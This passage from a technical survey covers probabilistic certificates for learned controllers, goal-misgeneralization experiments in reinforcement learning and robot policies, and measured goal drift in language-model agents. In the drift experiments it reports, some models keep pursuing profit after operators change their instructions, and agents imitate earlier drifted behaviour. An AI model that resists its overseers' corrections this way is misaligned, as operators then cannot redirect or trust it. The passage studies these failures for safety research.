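The calculation limits the overall failure rate but doesn't show where the failures are. Suppose an engineer tests a system with twelve state variables from a million starting states spread evenly over a box, but in service the machine always starts in the central half of each variable's range. That central region is one 4,096th of the box. If all the undetected failures lie there, the failure rate in service could be 4,096 times the tested limit, or 1.2 per cent. In general, the tested limit must be multiplied by the largest ratio of any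 starting state's frequency in service to its frequency in the test.

An adversary who can choose the starting state needs only one that leads to failure, however small a share of the volume such states occupy. This is why gradient searches and targeted pushes exposed weaknesses that random tests had missed in the experiments described earlier.

The problems a test is likely to find also depend on whether it samples trajectories or single states. Suppose the region is shrunk to 30 per cent of its width around the target. In twelve dimensions, a million states sampled uniformly from the full region will more likely than not all miss this smaller copy, but every trajectory that converges to the target must enter it. If $V$ fails to fall there, a test on single states would probably miss the problem, even though it affects every run that converges.

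### Certificates learned from trajectories

Sampled trajectories can also serve as training data for a certificate. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis*, train a neural $V$ on $N$ recorded trajectories without using the system's equations. Their guarantee has the form

$$\mathbb{P}^N\Bigl\{\,\mathbb{P}\{\text{a new trajectory violates the conditions on } V\} \le \varepsilon\,\Bigr\} \ge 1 - \beta.$$

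The inner probability is over one new trajectory from the same distribution as the training data. The outer probability accounts for randomness in sampling the training data. With probability at most $\beta$, the $N$ sampled trajectories are so unrepresentative that the limit $\varepsilon$ is wrong.

A certificate trained on the same trajectories normally needs a separate test set. Rickard and colleagues avoid this by recording which trajectories influenced the training. If 10 of the 1,000 would have produced exactly the same $V$ on their own, the other 990 can be treated much like unseen test data. The fewer trajectories needed to produce $V$, the smaller $\varepsilon$ is.

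The conditions cover a fixed number of steps, $T$. For safety, $V$ may rise at each step, as long as the rise is less than $1/T$ of the gap between its highest value over the starting states and its lowest value over the unsafe states, so it can't close the gap within $T$ steps. These conditions do not make any set forward-invariant, and the system may become unsafe at step $T+1$.

The certificates were compared with a direct test of whether each trajectory behaved well. Both methods used 1,000 trajectories of a system with two state variables, at 99.999 per cent confidence.

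| Property | Limit on failures, certificate | Limit on failures, direct test | Time, certificate | Time, direct test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal | 2.6% | 1.1% | 4.4 hours | 2.5 s |
| Stay safe | 4.4% | 1.1% | 2.1 hours | 6 s |
| Both | 3.5% | 1.1% | 4.1 hours | 6 s |

If the aim is only to limit the failure rate, the direct test is better in every row. On a modified system where about 1.3 per cent of runs were unsafe, the certificate gave a limit of 39 per cent, compared with 3.8 per cent from the direct test. A certificate is still useful for other purposes, and Rickard and colleagues hope to use theirs to design policies.

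Some sampling methods give the stronger guarantee that, with high confidence, every trajectory is safe. They need a known limit on how steep the functions are, and the number of samples grows exponentially with dimension. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis*, compared their approach with one such method on a jet-engine model with two state variables. The method needed 257,149 samples to give this guarantee at 99 per cent confidence. Their own approach used 1,000 trajectories at the same confidence, but allowed up to 1.5 per cent of new trajectories to violate the certificate. On a system with four state variables, they calculated that even $10^{19}$ samples would give the stronger method no useful confidence.

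*From Global to Local* (2026) replaces the steepness limit with a bound, estimated from samples, on how far a learned policy's trajectories diverge when they start from nearby states. This method doesn't require knowing the limit, but its certificate is still probabilistic.

### Proof and sampling on the same system

Kong and colleagues applied both approaches to the same family of noisy linear systems. The complete proof took 14 seconds with two state variables, 71 minutes with four and 32 hours with five. The sampling approach, using a million sampled states, took 31 seconds with five variables and 94 seconds with ten.

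For ten variables, the conditions on $V$ hold in all but at most 0.013 per cent of the box, with confidence $1 - 10^{-9}$. If they also hold in the remainder, the system reaches its goal safely with probability at least 99.9994 per cent. Kong and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. If the conditions fail in the remainder, the 99.9994 per cent bound is unsupported, because a run may pass through that region.

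Sampling was more than 3,000 times as fast for the same five-variable system, but it did not bound the chance of success. An engineer who can simulate the system would do better to sample whole runs, because this directly bounds that chance for the distribution of starting states used in the test.

### SCORE and the largest value of V's derivative

Counting violations ignores how close the other states came to a violation. If a million samples of $\dot V$ all lie below −5, a positive value somewhere seems less likely than if many lie just below zero. *SCORE* (Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa, 2026) uses extreme-value theory, the statistics of record values, to estimate the highest value of $\dot V$ in a region.

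SCORE starts many searches at random states. Each follows the gradient of $\dot V$ uphill, with some added noise. The program sorts the results into blocks, keeps the highest value in each block, and fits a standard curve with a location $\mu$, a scale $\sigma$ and a shape $\xi$. If $\xi$ is negative, the curve ends at a ceiling of

$$\mu - \sigma/\xi.$$

The program repeats the fit on resampled data to get an upper confidence limit for this ceiling. It accepts the region if the limit is below zero and the curve fits the data well. A small set around the equilibrium needs a separate proof.

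On a Van der Pol oscillator, where the true region of attraction is known, sum-of-squares programming certified 95 per cent of the region's area. SCORE accepted 83 per cent at 99 per cent confidence when given the same $V$, and 37 per cent with a simpler $V$ of its own. In two dimensions, SCORE therefore gives a smaller region and a weaker guarantee than sum-of-squares programming.

SCORE's advantage is scale. With a limit of ten minutes, it reached 500 state variables at a nominal confidence of 99.99 per cent, while sum-of-squares programming reached 20 and the methods with a neural $V$ and an SMT solver reached between 2 and 10. However, the 500-variable system is linear, and standard linear algebra finds an exact Lyapunov function for such a system within seconds. The test therefore shows that SCORE can run at this size, but not that it can certify anything other methods can't. The test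 also used neither a neural policy nor a neural $V$.

The theory behind the ceiling assumes that $\dot V$ has an isolated highest point and falls away from it at the same power of distance in every direction. For a smooth peak in $n$ dimensions, $\xi$ is $-2/n$. With 500 variables, $\xi$ is $-0.004$, which puts the ceiling $250\sigma$ above $\mu$. Estimating $\xi$ as $-0.005$ instead would lower the ceiling by $50\sigma$, so a small error in $\xi$ could turn a rejection into an acceptance.

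A valid certificate will often violate the assumption about the peak. $\dot V$ approaches zero near the equilibrium, so its highest value usually lies on the edge of the small excluded set. From that point, $\dot V$ falls linearly with distance straight outward but quadratically along the edge. A similar calculation using both powers still gives a finite upper bound, so this gap looks fixable.

Neural policies raise harder problems. If a quadrotor behaves the same way whichever direction it faces, $\dot V$ can have a circle of equally high points, which the theory excludes. The theory also requires $\dot V$ to be continuous, but it can jump from one value to another if $V$ is a ReLU network.

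SCORE also assumes that the searches have run long enough to visit all the important peaks in the right proportions. Zanotta and colleagues acknowledge that finite runs cannot in general confirm this, and call the result a conditional certificate. Suppose $\dot V$ has a broad peak at −0.1 and a spike at +0.05 so narrow that no search climbs it. The data then come only from the broad peak, the curve fits well, and SCORE accepts the region. Ruling out such a spike would require a bound on how sharply the networks can vary throughout the region, which is the computationally intensive calculation that sampling avoids.

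## Experiments in which agents competently pursue the wrong goal

So far we have assumed that the designer chooses the target, and considered only whether the policy reaches it. But an agent trained by reinforcement learning can also learn its own target from the rewards it receives, and that target may match the designer's only under training conditions.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of agents competently pursuing the wrong goal. Their best-known agent plays CoinRun, a video game in which a figure starts at the left of a level and must get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points, and nothing else scores. The agent trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to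 a wall. In the test levels, the coin was at a random reachable place. The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, generally ignoring the coin. The experiment remains a standard illustration of the problem, for instance in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

Three maze tasks gave similar results. In the first, a mouse trained with cheese always in the top right corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. In the second, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. In the third, only opening chests earned reward, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. It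 sometimes spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

An agent that ignores the coin still picks up many coins, because they lie in its path. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) therefore compared a standard agent with a crude rule that moves right and jumps at random. They also tested two versions of their proprietary method, ACE.

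| Policy | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Crude rule, always right | 55.5% |
| Standard agent | 59.1% |
| ACE, pursuing both candidate goals | 65.4% |
| ACE, after a person picked the right goal | 71.7% |

Without the first row, the 59 per cent result could look like a mediocre attempt at the intended goal. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the standard agent's small lead to its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent jumped endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

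Langosco and colleagues also examined the agent's critic, the value network that guides its training. The critic's output was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin had no discernible effect on it. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the agent went through it all 114 times it reached the wall, although the critic's value peaked just before the wall. The policy and the critic had therefore learned different wrong goals. A certificate built from this critic would have put the target at the wall, where the policy doesn't stop.

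### Telling a wrong goal from lost competence

An agent that scores badly in new conditions may simply have stopped functioning. Langosco and colleagues separate the two cases by asking which of two explanations makes the agent's trajectory $\tau$ more probable. The first explanation averages over possible goals, each with a reward function $R$ and a prior weight $\eta(R)$:

$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R).$$

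The second, $p_{\text{device}}(\tau)$, averages in the same way over fixed rules that react to the surroundings without pursuing a goal. A policy has misgeneralized its goal if its reward in the new conditions is low and $p_{\text{agent}}$ exceeds $p_{\text{device}}$ on average.

They tried this on scripted paths across a 20-by-20 grid. For paths that led efficiently to the goal's old location, the probability of the goal-directed explanation was 0.9999, the same as for paths to the true goal. For paths that wandered at random unless they happened on a memorized route, the probability was 0.07. The calculation becomes intractable in larger environments, so the researchers did not apply it to the CoinRun agent. For that agent, they counted deaths and stuck runs separately from runs that reached the end without the coin. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) criticizes the definition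 for leaving "low reward" without a formal meaning.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) also require that the agent be capable of the intended goal in the new conditions, meaning that a little tuning would be enough to make it succeed. One of their agents had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and had trained alongside a partner that knew the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which was a loss of competence. When they swapped the partner for one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and repeatedly collected penalties, although it could observe its own rewards, and did far worse than a policy that acts at random.

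A safety engineer should respond differently to an agent that is incompetent than to one that competently pursues the wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that a better model of the world helps an incompetent planning agent, but can make matters worse if the agent plans towards the wrong goal.

### Robot arms that reach for the old place

The coin result has a close counterpart in current robot policies. Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and output the movements of a robot arm. Several score above 90 per cent on LIBERO, a widely used simulated test. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) moved the objects, and success fell to zero or nearly zero in many cases. When an arm was told to pick up a bottle of salad dressing that was no longer in the scene, it closed its gripper where the bottle used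 to stand. It made nearly the same movements when the instruction was "xxx".

Zhou and colleagues call this memorization. Whether it also counts as a wrong goal depends on whether the models could have found the moved object. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on six models in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*. Five closed the gripper almost exclusively at the requested object's old position, where another object now stood. The sixth, $\pi_{0.5}$, reached the moved object in 42 of 200 trials.

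In $\pi_{0.5}$, the instruction can affect the arm through two pathways. In the first, the image-processing part of the network uses the object's name to locate it, and the part that produces movements uses the result. In the second, the movement part receives the instruction directly. Zhang and colleagues blocked each pathway in turn and counted reaches by a stricter rule. Under this rule, the intact model scored 29 out of 200, compared with 0 when the image pathway was blocked and 64 when the direct pathway was blocked. The model could therefore locate the object to some extent, but the direct pathway usually sent the arm to the familiar place instead.

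On one set of tasks, strengthening the first pathway and suppressing the second, without retraining, raised reaches from 22 to 53 per cent and completed tasks from 17 to 41 per cent. By the criterion of Shah and colleagues, much of the failure of $\pi_{0.5}$ therefore comes from pursuing the wrong goal. $\pi_0$, an older related model, never reached the moved object whichever pathway was blocked. This looks more like a missing ability, though the two arms usually made the same mistake.

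No test in the original scenes would have revealed the conflict. Both pathways pointed to the same spot in those scenes, so $\pi_{0.5}$ still reached the object in 199 of 200 trials when the direct pathway was blocked.

### Which goal an agent learns

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a more accidental cause for agents' apparent preference for colour over shape. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in small mazes, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the mazes it trains on. Most of the agents preferred a yellow gem to a red line. When the line was green rather than red, many preferred the line and others the gem.

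A computer image stores yellow as red plus green. An agent that learned to detect the yellow line through the green channel would also treat a green line as its target, while an agent that used the red channel would not. Which channel an agent used was arbitrary. Most agents remained competent throughout. A trained agent needs about 4 steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for a random agent. Two agents with the same training procedure and equal skill can therefore have different goals, so checking one is little help in predicting what the other will pursue.

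Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether an agent's training history predicts the goal it pursues. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape, most in two stages with a different object in each, and tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects. Preference scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted, for 90 per cent of the remaining pairs, which object an agent would reach more often. Shape affected these preferences more than colour did, and goals from the first stage persisted after the second.

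Their model gives each feature a weight and values an object at the sum of its features' weights. In the simplest version, each stage of training raises the weights of the goal's features equally until they add up to a fixed total, say 2. Training on red crosses gives "red" and "cross" a weight of 1 each. If the agent is next trained on black crosses, they start with a value of 1 because "cross" already has that weight. The missing 1 is split equally between the two features, leaving "cross" at 1.5 and "black" at 0.5. The agent should now prefer a red ring to a black ring, although its latest training was all on black objects.

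The full model uses the same 57 adjustable numbers for all 298 agents, whose networks have 4.8 million parameters each. It also predicted the preferences of agents from kinds of training it had not been fitted to. It has only been tried on one type of network in one type of maze, with one seed per training history. Given what Ramanauskas and Şimşek found about seeds, it is better suited to predicting which goals are likely than to certifying a particular agent.

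### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to vary the goal in training. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels, the CoinRun agent did far better at test. CoinRun's 100,000 levels already differed in layout, but that variation did not prevent the failure. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) makes the same point about robots, where more data helps only if it contains the relevant variation. In the cheese maze, agents kept using location as a guide until the cheese varied within quite a large region near the corner.

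*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why an agent may still learn to go to the corner rather than the cheese, even if a few training levels put the cheese elsewhere. If rewards are scaled so that an agent can earn at most 1 in a level, and the cheese is away from the corner in one level out of a thousand, an agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 on average. Training that stops within 0.001 of the best possible score can therefore produce this agent.

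Their alternative trains the agent against an adversary that searches for levels with high regret, the difference between the best policy's score on a level and the agent's score. For the corner-seeking agent, these are the levels with the cheese elsewhere, so the adversary keeps choosing them until the agent learns to look for the cheese. If training brings the agent within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest achievable worst-case regret, a theorem guarantees that its score is within $\varepsilon$ of the best score on every mixture of levels the adversary could have chosen. This is the same idea as training a controller on counterexamples, except that no verifier confirms the result at the end.

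In the experiments, ordinary training worked only once the exceptions made up about 10 per cent of levels in two grid worlds and 1 per cent in a third. The strongest adversary, which could compute regret exactly, still worked when they made up one level in 100,000. In practice regret has to be estimated, and in a version of the keys-and-chests task one adversary with poor estimates did worse than ordinary training. The method also needs a correct reward in the unusual levels, and the adversary must either encounter such levels or be able to create them.

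Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, showed GPT-4 examples of an agent's behaviour in the cheese maze. In 80 per cent of queries, GPT-4 detected that the examples did not distinguish the cheese from its location. They then had GPT-4 compare pairs of runs in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, and used a reward learned from its preferences for the last third of the agent's training, which took place in the original mazes. Test scores improved for seven sizes of the region where the cheese could appear in those mazes, but not when the region was a single square.

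Another approach leaves the wrong goal in place and has the agent ask for help in unfamiliar situations. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent hand control to an expert whenever it was uncertain. The agent mostly did this after reaching the right-hand wall, when it had already missed the coin. The methods that didn't need access to the test levels did no better than asking for help at random moments.

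To see how well a helper could decide when to call the expert, they trained one on the test levels. Given the raw image, the helper called the expert 11.4 per cent of the time when the coin was visible and never when it was not. Given the agent's internal features instead, it called 6.1 per cent of the time with the coin visible and 13.4 per cent without. This suggests that the agent's network does not represent the coin at all, which makes sense, since it never needed to in training.

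### What a certificate would have shown

Put the coin experiment on a line. An agent at position $x$ moves halfway towards 1 at each step, and the coin sits at $g$, which was always 1 in training:

$$x' = x + 0.5\,(1 - x).$$

The distance to 1 halves at each step, so $V = (x-1)^2$ falls by a factor of four for every $x$ and every $g$. This certifies convergence to 1 regardless of where the coin is.

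Now let $V = (x-g)^2$, the squared distance to the coin. On the training slice, where $g = 1$, this is the same function as before, so it passes the check again. The check fails once the domain includes $g = 0$. At $x = g = 0$, the agent is on the coin and $V = 0$, but its next step takes it to $x = 0.5$ and $V$ rises to 0.25.

| Function | Coin positions checked | Result | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
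| $(x-1)^2$ | 0 to 1 | Valid | The agent goes to 1 wherever the coin is |
| $(x-g)^2$ | 1 only | Valid | The agent goes to the coin if the coin is at 1 |
| $(x-g)^2$ | 0 to 1 | Counterexample | The agent can walk away from the coin |

The first and third rows together are a formal counterpart to what Langosco and colleagues did with probabilities. A valid certificate for the wrong target rules out lost competence, and the counterexample shows that the target is wrong. The counterexample alone would be weaker evidence, because $V$ can also rise under a policy that eventually reaches the intended target. A short simulation from $x = g = 0$ rules this out here, since the agent leaves and never returns.

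For a coin at $g < 1$, $V$ rises only when $x$ lies between $g - (1-g)/3$ and 1. With the coin at 0.75, that range is 0.67 to 1. An agent that starts at 0 moves to 0.5, reaches the coin at 0.75, and leaves it at the next step. A test that counted contact with the coin would record a success, much like the 55 per cent for the crude rule in CoinRun.

A certificate can expose a wrong goal if the goal is a state variable, appears in the property to be proved, and varies over the certified domain. If any of these conditions fails, the certificate may be valid even though the policy steadily pursues the wrong target.

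The domain must also be wide enough to show whether the agent responds to the coin's position. Suppose the agent only has to settle within 0.1 of the coin. The policy above then does what the designer wants for every $g$ strictly between 0.9 and 1.1. This range is the agent's goal-preserving region with respect to the coin's position. A certificate over it would be valid and useful, but would not reveal that the agent ignores the coin.

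The policy $x' = x + 0.5\,(g - x)$ passes for every $x$ and $g$, and training on counterexamples could find it, provided that $g$ is among the policy's inputs. A policy that receives only $x$ acts the same way wherever the coin is, so it cannot converge to the coin in two different positions, and no choice of $V$ can make the proof succeed. The CoinRun agent is a milder case, because its input includes the coin but the features its network computes apparently do not.

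### How often the three conditions can be met

All three are feasible for a machine whose target is a point in space, but they require a few more state variables, and verification time grows steeply with their number.

Control engineers often avoid this work by describing the state relative to the target. A policy that receives only $x - g$ can't memorize a place, because its input doesn't include absolute position. If the machine also behaves the same everywhere, one proof covers every target. This shortcut doesn't work for a policy that receives its absolute position, such as the one in the example.

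The property to certify is harder to write when the goal is not a location. In the keys-and-chests experiment, it would have to count opened chests, not keys. A proof that the agent eventually holds every key would be valid but would not reveal that the agent pursues keys instead of chests.

Choosing what to vary is harder still, because the relevant variable may not be the goal itself. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a world with monsters, where shields gave protection but no reward. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In longer episodes, the agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. A certificate would have exposed this only if the designer had thought to include a world without monsters in its domain. Shah and colleagues note that any training environment holds countless features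 fixed, such as the absence of a pandemic or the price of clean water.

Sometimes the intended goal and an unintended one differ only in cases where the designer cannot easily tell them apart. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of an agent trained to judge whether code is correct. The agent may learn to predict the correct label or the label a human engineer would give, and both are optimal if the engineer made no mistakes in the training data. To test which one it learned, someone has to supply code that fools the engineer and know whether that code is correct.

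Policies that see only images are also harder to certify. In the mazes of Ramanauskas and Şimşek, the agent receives an image of 64 by 64 pixels in three colours, or 12,288 numbers, none of which is the position of the goal. A proof about that position needs a function that turns the state of the world into an image, so that the verifier can trace how a change in $g$ affects the image and then the action. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) notes that complex scenes have no formula for this function, and trains a network to generate the images instead. According to *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), the verification of vision-based systems remains largely open, and a guarantee holds for the real system only to the extent that the model of sensor and scene is faithful. If an image-generating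 network were trained only on recordings with the coin at the end, its images of coins elsewhere could be wrong, and a certificate covering those other positions would prove little about the real system.

If a simulator can move the goal, ordinary testing can often reveal that an agent is pursuing the wrong one, without any proof. The standard CoinRun agent missed the coin in 41 per cent of random levels, so ten runs would have exposed the problem with a probability of 99.5 per cent. A proof is more useful when the intended and learned goals require different behaviour only in rare situations. If this happens in one level out of 100,000, as in the hardest setting of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, 10,000 random test runs have only about a 10 per cent chance of including such a level.

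## Language-model agents: measured drift and proposed stability models

A language-model agent usually receives its goal in writing, as part of the text it reads before each action, whereas the CoinRun and maze agents acquired their goals in training. Over a long run, the rest of that text, including the record of the agent's earlier actions, can gradually draw the agent away from its goal, even though its weights never change. Researchers call this goal drift.

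### What the state is

At each step, the model reads the transcript so far, which contains its instructions, incoming messages, and its past actions and their results. It then writes either a reply or a tool call, which is a command that other software carries out. The full state is the transcript plus anything the tools can change, such as files or bank accounts.

This makes a Lyapunov argument hard even to set up. The transcript keeps growing, so the system has no equilibrium in the strict sense. A stability claim can only concern some quantity computed from the transcript, the surroundings or the model's internals. The transition rule is also random, and it is unknown because nobody has equations for how users, websites and a network with billions of weights respond to each other. Wang (2026) points out in *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* that making the model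 always choose its most probable next word removes only one source of randomness, because inputs and tool results still vary.

Researchers also don't agree on how to measure distance from a goal. The experiments below measure it by money invested in the wrong shares, differences between two models' predictions, and positions in a network's internal activations.

### Drift in a simulated investment firm

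Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of an invented firm's share portfolio. The system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions at the top of the transcript, set the agent's goal as either maximizing profit or minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. No shares served both goals. For 30 simulated quarters, the agent received emails and news articles that pushed it toward the opposite goal, though none directly instructed it to change.

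The drift score compares each run under pressure with a run without it. If the agent puts 80 per cent of its budget into the right shares without pressure and 60 per cent under pressure, the score is 0.2. Across 20 random seeds, agents whose prompt only stated the goal ended with average scores of 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit, and 0.25 to 0.37 when it was emissions. A prompt that called the goal the agent's "one and only" goal reduced drift significantly in every case.

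In a harder test, the agent first had to pursue profit as a means to its real goal of cutting emissions, then notice when to switch to that goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, though it sometimes failed to sell enough of those it held from the first phase. In some runs that phase was longer than 90,000 tokens (word fragments). GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a first phase of only 16 quarters.

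To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with meaningless filler of the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's past replies with random strings, drift rose with the number of such replies. This suggests that the agents were imitating their own apparent past behaviour, but most of the correlations supporting this were not statistically significant.

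If agents do imitate their past behaviour, a history of drift should cause more drift. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Inherited Goal Drift* on seven newer model variants with profit as the goal. In ten runs each, all seven stayed at or near zero drift through 30 quarters of pressure. The models then took over a recorded run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30 quarters, and continued it for ten more. The last column of the table shows a harder takeover, in which GPT-4o mini had first pursued emissions for 32 quarters and then had ten quarters to switch to profit.

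| Model | 30 quarters of pressure | After taking over the drifted run | After taking over the run with a goal switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | No drift | Returns to the goal | Returns to the goal |
| GPT-5-mini | No drift | Returns to the goal | No consistent full return |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with and without thinking | No drift | No consistent return | No consistent full return |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | No drift | No consistent return | No consistent full return |
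| Gemini 2.5 Flash, standard | No drift | Drift usually grows | No consistent full return |
| Qwen3-235B | No drift | Drift usually grows | No consistent full return |

In the harder takeover, most models identified the right goal and spent new money on it, but kept the shares that GPT-4o mini had bought for the other goal. A measure based on what the agents wrote would therefore have shown less drift than one based on their holdings.

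### The takeover as a test for a basin

In control terms, the emails are a repeated disturbance and the takeover is a displaced starting state. All seven models withstood the disturbance, but only the two GPT-5 variants consistently returned from the displaced start. For Qwen3-235B and standard Gemini 2.5 Flash, the intended behaviour looks like an equilibrium with a limited basin of attraction. The plant $\dot x = x^3 - x$ has such an equilibrium at zero, returning to it from 0.9 but diverging from 1.1. In these experiments, a history of wrong actions moved agents out of the basin much more effectively than outside argument did.

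This evidence locates the basin only roughly. The first takeover starts from a single recorded run, so it tests one point outside the intended behaviour and does not find the boundary. Ten quarters may be too few to distinguish a slow return from no return. In the pressure test, ten runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The developers have since released newer models, whose basins may be larger.

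The score also hides part of the state. If $A$ is the amount invested in the right shares, $B$ the amount in the wrong ones and $T$ the total budget, Menon and colleagues define drift as

$$\tfrac12 - \tfrac12\cdot\frac{A - B}{T}.$$

An agent that splits its money equally between right and wrong shares scores 0.5, and so does one that invests nothing, though the two may well behave differently in the next quarter.

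The basin depends on the environment as well as the model. In a second simulation, agents had to rank insured patients ahead of uninsured ones in an emergency room while messages urged them to go by medical need. Of the models that took over a drifted run, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift. Menon and colleagues suspect that the simpler task made recovery easier.

A strong pull towards past behaviour can also keep an agent pursuing a goal that its designers have withdrawn. In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 quarters, then the researchers edited the system prompt to ask for lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking turned off consistently kept pursuing profit. With thinking on, Sonnet usually switched to the new goal, and the GPT and Gemini models reliably did. If the intended goal includes accepting correction, as in Hudson's work, an agent that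 keeps pursuing its old goal has left the goal-preserving region, even if its behaviour looks stable.

### Do conversations settle?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues argue in *Drift No More?* (2025) that drift in conversations levels off. At each turn $t$, they measure the Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_t$ between the model's probabilities for the next words and those of GPT-4.1, their reference for goal-consistent behaviour. $D_t$ is zero when the two models' probabilities are identical.

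The experiments covered three open models and two tasks. In the first task, the model rewrote a passage over eight turns under fixed rules, while new requests increasingly conflicted with those rules. In the second, it played a customer with a set goal in simulated service dialogues. The divergence $D_t$ fluctuated in both tasks without a sustained rise. Restating the goal at turns 4 and 7 of the service dialogues lowered average divergence by 6 to 12 per cent.

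Those are the measurements. The equilibrium comes from fitting a straight line to the change from one turn to the next, $D_{t+1} - D_t = a + bD_t$. Dongre and colleagues interpret a negative slope $b$ as a restoring force towards the level $D^* = -a/b$. Rearranged, the line becomes

$$D_{t+1} - D^* = (1 + b)(D_t - D^*).$$

If each turn's divergence were an independent random draw, the slope would be about −1, because an unusually high value would be followed on average by an ordinary one. Four of the six fitted slopes lie between −0.96 and −1.25, so they are hard to distinguish from this case, in which there is no restoring force. The steepest slope, −2.444, implies an unstable equilibrium, since a deviation of 1 becomes −1.44 at the next turn and 2.09 at the one after. An eight-turn conversation provides only seven changes for fitting the line. Dongre and colleagues call their convergence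 bound interpretive.

A model can also pursue the same goal in different words, so its divergence from GPT-4.1 can stay steady while its distance from the goal changes. Behaviour that has settled may still be unwanted. Wang inserted unwanted content into conversations with Llama 3.1 8B, followed it with unrelated turns, and checked whether the content still affected the replies. An inserted preference, such as always recommending one programming language, still affected the replies at turn 10 in all ten runs. A personal style of signing off dropped from nine runs to one, and the model rejected a false claim about the capital of France from the start.

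### The default character inside the network

Another place to look for a stable region is in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models answer the same questions in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. In all three models, these averages varied most along a direction running from fantastical characters to professional ones, and the default assistant character lay close to the professional end. The Assistant Axis is the direction from the average role to this default.

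The researchers then had other models play the user in 100 conversations on each of four topics. The tested models stayed within the assistant range when helping with code or writing, but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI.

The latest user message predicted 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in a model's position on the axis, but only 10 per cent of the variation in how far it had moved since its last reply. Each message therefore seems largely to set the position anew, rather than the model being drawn back to a default as it would be in a basin of attraction. The data do not rule out some memory, because the latest message itself depends on the earlier conversation. A direct test for a basin would push the model away from its default, return to neutral topics, and compare its subsequent positions with those of a model that had not been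 pushed.

Lu and colleagues also enforced a boundary. If $v$ is the axis, scaled to length 1, and $h$ is the activation at some layer of the network, they replace $h$ with

$$h - v\,\min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0).$$

Here $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the position on the axis. If the limit $\tau$ is 5, the formula raises a position of 3 to 5 and leaves positions above 5 unchanged. No transcript can therefore take the position below $\tau$ at the layers where the formula operates. This guarantee is exact and needs no Lyapunov function, because the intervention enforces it directly.

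Yet the limit does not guarantee good behaviour. On 1,100 prompts that used role-play to elicit harmful replies, it cut the rate of such replies by nearly 60 per cent without reducing scores on four ability tests. Distance from the default character is also a poor measure of distance from intended behaviour. The roles of angel and demon lie about equally far from the assistant, but a model playing the demon gave harmful answers more often than one playing the angel.

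### Lyapunov arguments for agents

Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, include the agent's memory, adjustable parameters and goal settings in the state. Their main theorem concludes that the physical system and all these variables converge to zero if

$$\gamma > c_{\text{adapt}} + c_{\text{goal}} + c_{\text{delay}} + c_{\text{switch}} + c_{\text{software}}.$$

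The left side is the rate at which a Lyapunov function $V$ shrinks while the parameters and goal stay fixed. The terms on the right are the amounts by which the agent can reduce this rate when it adapts its parameters, changes its goal settings, responds late, switches controllers and rearranges its software. In one simulation $\gamma$ is 0.609. Adaptation reduces it by 0.120, delay by 0.075 and switching by 0.197, which leaves a margin of 0.217. The switching term is $\ln 2.2 / 4$ because each switch can multiply $V$ by up to 2.2 and switches are at least 4 seconds apart on average.

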